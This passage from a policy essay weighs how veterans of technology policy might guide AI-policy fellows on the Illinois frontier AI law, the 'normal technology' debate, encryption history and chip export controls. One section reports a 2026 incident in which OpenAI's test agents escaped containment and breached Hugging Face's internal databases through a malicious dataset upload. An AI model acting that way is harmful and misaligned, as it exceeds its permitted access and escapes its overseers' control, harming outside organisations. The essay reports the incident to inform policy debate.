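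The definitions will need more attention. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A dangerous model could also stay under the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The revenue test limits how many companies face the heavier duties, but a new company that has raised billions and sold little would avoid them. Both thresholds need a revision date as much as a treaty limit would, and a veteran would also check for funding to revise them.

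She would also worry about the audits. Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy program every two years. The firm judged the program effective for 2015 to 2017, a period when Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. The Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and Cooley (2026) thinks that it moves regulation from documents toward evidence that a company's processes work. A fellow should check whether the auditors may examine the company's systems or only its paperwork.

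Veterans also know that a company rarely has to defeat a bill, because it can ask for a narrower definition, a later start date, or a clause that stops injured people from suing. Illinois gave private citizens no right to sue under the act, although that doesn't prove that lobbyists influenced that decision. Transformer reported that Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

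Companies can also argue for a single national rule to replace the state ones. They have a point, since each of the three state laws applies to any developer whose models are available in that state. But some companies want consistency and others want a weaker rule. Someone who went through the same argument over privacy law would ask to read the proposed national rule before taking a side.

### The case that AI is normal technology

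*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case for treating AI like earlier technologies. The essay puts electricity and the internet in the same class, so "normal" does not mean minor.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a new AI method affects society slowly, because companies must first turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations must change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before output per worker rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

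Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from any source. Their measures include early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and much of the Illinois law therefore fits their approach. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think governments could not enforce it for long and that it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

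The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about speed. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main obstacles lie outside the systems. For example, an AI that redesigns itself would still have to wait for a drug trial or a change in the law.

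The journalist Derek Thompson made a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which is about whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about danger, because AI can develop abilities that its makers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which slow adoption doesn't settle. So a mentor who is right that AI will change offices slowly can still be wrong about its dangers.

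The evidence on adoption mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2026 only about one in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and a firm that uses it once a week counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Capabilities have grown much faster, judging by the length of the coding tasks that agents can complete. Narayanan and Kapoor expected rapid gains and don't think these refute their view, but they also dispute how much the gains amount to. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes their proposal that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. In an August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance*, they conclude from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That is evidence against a self-improvement loop starting soon, though it rests on only two cases.

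The events of July 2026 fit the argument less easily. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into some of its internal databases. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), over a weekend the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it and took tens of thousands of automated actions. OpenAI then said that the intruders were its own models, one of which it was still testing internally. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that nobody had seen a language model act with so much autonomy in a cyber operation.

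Two security companies thought that such descriptions missed the point. Bitdefender blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test system, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* objected to inflated claims about AI. Even if both are right about the cause, the episode is not reassuring, because OpenAI had strong reasons to contain the test and still failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that a badly behaved system would fail in minor settings long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the unreleased model helped break into a real company before any business had adopted it. However, Hugging Face's own monitoring noticed the attack, which is roughly how resilience should work.

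### Waiting for proof of harm

The Clinton administration's hands-off policy on the internet reversed its earlier position. In December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore said that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them to industry. Simon, in the Wilson Quarterly, calls the change "an extraordinary turnabout." By July 1997 the White House was arguing in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* that companies should lead and that regulation would probably be out of date before it took effect, especially if it was specific to one technology. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who led eighteen agencies' work on the framework, described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). A joint statement with Australia the next year recommended a "light touch"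 wherever regulation was necessary (White House, 1998).

Online commerce flourished, so many people who worked on internet policy learned to wait for evidence of harm before regulating. They sometimes forget how much the government did in the meantime. The Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce called for copyright treaties and common rules for online contracts. It also recommended monitoring electronic payments case by case because rules might be needed later. In 2000 Congress gave electronic signatures legal force, which Narayanan and Kapoor credit with building trust in online trade.

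Waiting to regulate works when people can see a harm early, trace it to its cause and still repair the damage. A cheated online shopper complains, and the law can catch up. Social media was a worse fit, because researchers still dispute which harms it caused. In AI, waiting suits wrong tax advice from a chatbot better than the theft of a powerful model, because nobody can take back the stolen copies. Government is also slow to respond once there is proof. In Illinois, audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law.

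Those who want to wait have a serious argument about government. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* contends that officials tend to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense, and any veteran of a lobbying fight can supply examples. Some critics of the technology industry also want to focus on the present, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) puts the harms AI already causes ahead of possible catastrophes. The sponsor of Illinois's AI safety law replies that safeguards should come "before a preventable catastrophe occurs," as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. She calls the law bipartisan, and the state's Senate Republicans described it without criticizing it.

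*Radical Optionality* accepts that the uncertainty is deep but warns that delay has risks too. A government that isn't ready to act can fund research instead of just waiting. From 1972 until the 1990s, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 technical reports. It cost $22 million a year when Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it in the name of smaller government. Kevin Kosar of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and Zach Graves of FAI have since argued for rebuilding something like it. A mentor inclined to wait for proof should be able to say who is collecting it.

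### Regulating uses and leaving the technology alone

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Many technology lawyers concluded from fights like this one that the law should punish misuse of a tool rather than restrict the tool itself.

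Narayanan and Kapoor give a technical reason to apply the same rule to AI. Someone who plans to steal passwords might ask a model to collect public information about a company's staff and then write a persuasive email. A marketing department asks for the same things. The model has no information about what the email is for, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen spam filters, browsers and staff training. They also argue, on grounds of liberty, that a state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The liberty argument will appeal to both civil libertarians and conservatives wary of regulators.

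This approach suits many AI problems. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the choice. According to Jotwell, the essay's case against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A veteran of consumer protection could help a fellow find existing laws that apply, which newcomers often don't think to look for.

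The instinct to regulate uses assumes that there is a user and that the law can reach them. At Hugging Face there was no user in the ordinary sense, only a company running a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that testing is also a use, and a rule about testing would have applied. But that rule would govern how companies develop AI, which people who say "regulate uses" usually mean to leave alone. The Illinois law covers this stage by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

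Governments regulate other dangerous technologies at more than one stage. According to Lawfare, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies and also regulates who may fly it and how airlines maintain it. But aviation authorities know fairly well what makes a wing safe, and nobody has an equivalent standard for language models. A mentor may therefore reasonably object to licensing AI models while accepting a requirement that companies report how they test them.

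### Treating company claims as hype

People who worked on self-driving cars heard many confident predictions. In the mid-2010s, several companies expected to sell driverless cars within about five years, and most missed their dates. Narayanan and Kapoor write that progress has been gradual for more than two decades because developers could not let cars learn from fatal mistakes the way a chess program learns from lost games.

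Regulators also have good reason to distrust test scores. GPT-4 reportedly did better than 90% of people who take the bar exam, but much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer and doesn't appear on an exam. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

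This skepticism suits claims about what a product will do for customers. It becomes a bad habit when veterans apply it to everything a company announces, and it would have led them to the same mistake the biology experts made about the virology test.

Warnings of danger are harder to judge than promises. A company may exaggerate the power of its models to impress investors, or to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it can also be telling the truth to its own disadvantage. Hugging Face published its account of the July attack before OpenAI came forward, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI to know that agents had broken in. OpenAI's description of the attack as "unprecedented" deserves more doubt, because outsiders can't easily check that comparison.

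A fellow can apply a mentor's skepticism by asking, for each company claim, who outside the company could confirm it and what the company gains if people believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor list an essay questioning whether Google's agents really built an operating system for $916. They presented it as an argument for independent evaluation, which is more useful than disbelief.

### Assuming that software can't be contained

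The Clinton administration promised a light touch on internet commerce but also spent years trying to restrict encryption, software that scrambles messages so only the intended reader can read them. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications. They required licenses to export it, proposed a built-in way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad. Court rulings and the White House later undid the restrictions. Online banking now depends on encryption.

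Exporters could often sell only weak encryption with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption and that attackers could exploit this. Veterans of the encryption fight remember that a control can damage the security of law-abiding people long after the government has abandoned it.

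They are right to raise this with anyone who wants to restrict AI, but the comparison holds only in part:

| | Encryption, 1990s | AI model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder copy it? | Yes, almost free | Yes, almost free | No |
| Who can produce it? | Skilled programmers in many countries | A few companies at the frontier, others later | Very few manufacturers |
| What does it need to run? | An ordinary computer | Many chips, for the largest models | Power and a data center |

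The encryption lesson hardly applies until a company publishes a model's weights, after which it applies almost completely. Before publication, the weights are a secret file, and whether they get out depends on the company's ordinary security measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the best openly available models trail the best private ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can't gain much time. They accept that a few months may still be useful if defenders use them to fix weaknesses. Encryption is different, because delaying its spread by a few months would have protected nobody.

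Restriction can also keep tools from the people who need them for defense. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's response to the July attack, and that it used Chinese models instead. Nvidia then founded an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, so a fellow should weigh its enthusiasm accordingly. The complaint about safeguards seems sound, though, and a company could address it by giving verified defenders access to less restricted versions of its models without publishing the weights.

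### Chip export controls

Chips are the hard case for technology-policy veterans, because a former licensing official knows exactly how the controls work, but what they are meant to control is new. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rule limited computing speed and how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, and the Commerce Department tightened the rule a year later. Anyone who remembered companies selling 40-bit encryption could have predicted this, since companies design products to fit numerical limits. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of a later chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules, then allowed them again within months.

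Veterans' knowledge of export controls applies most directly to smuggling. A typical smuggler orders chips through a newly formed company in a third country and resells them. A former licensing officer would ask whether the buyer has a building with enough electricity for what it ordered, who really owns the buyer, and whether an inspector can go and count the machines. Large shipments are also bulky. 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, which weigh some 160 tonnes at about 130 kilograms a server. Customs officers have a chance of finding a shipment that size, but no chance of finding a model that someone downloads.

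A former export-control official's instincts are less reliable about what the controls achieve. Export rules traditionally cover goods that cross a border, but developers can rent chips remotely without the chips crossing one. Officials who worked on nuclear and missile exports also learned to think that keeping an item out of a country keeps the capability out. With AI, a developer who can't get the chips may still download a published model that someone else trained on them.

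Supporters and critics therefore often argue about different goals. If the goal is to keep dangerous abilities from all hostile actors, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that chip controls do little, for the same reason they expect any restriction to delay those actors by only months. If the goal is to limit how much AI a rival can train and run, the number of chips matters, and even an imperfectly enforced control can reduce it. Thompson views AI as a normal technology and favors letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Narayanan and Kapoor share that view of AI but call chip controls a modest intervention of a kind countries routinely use.

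Political divisions over chip export controls don't follow party lines. Conservatives who worry about China tend to favor the controls, while those who worry more about government interference may not. People who want American companies to sell freely argue that lost sales reduce research spending and encourage China to build its own chips. Those effects could well matter over ten years but not over two, so a fellow should ask which period a mentor has in mind.

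Chip export controls are among the main subjects of the IAPS fellowship. One of its mentors works on ways for a chip to report its location, and these might also help governments verify AI treaties. A former licensing officer could tell a fellow what an agency should do when a chip registered in Singapore reports a location elsewhere, and how long the agency would probably take. The fellow should ask an engineer whether a smuggler could fake the report.
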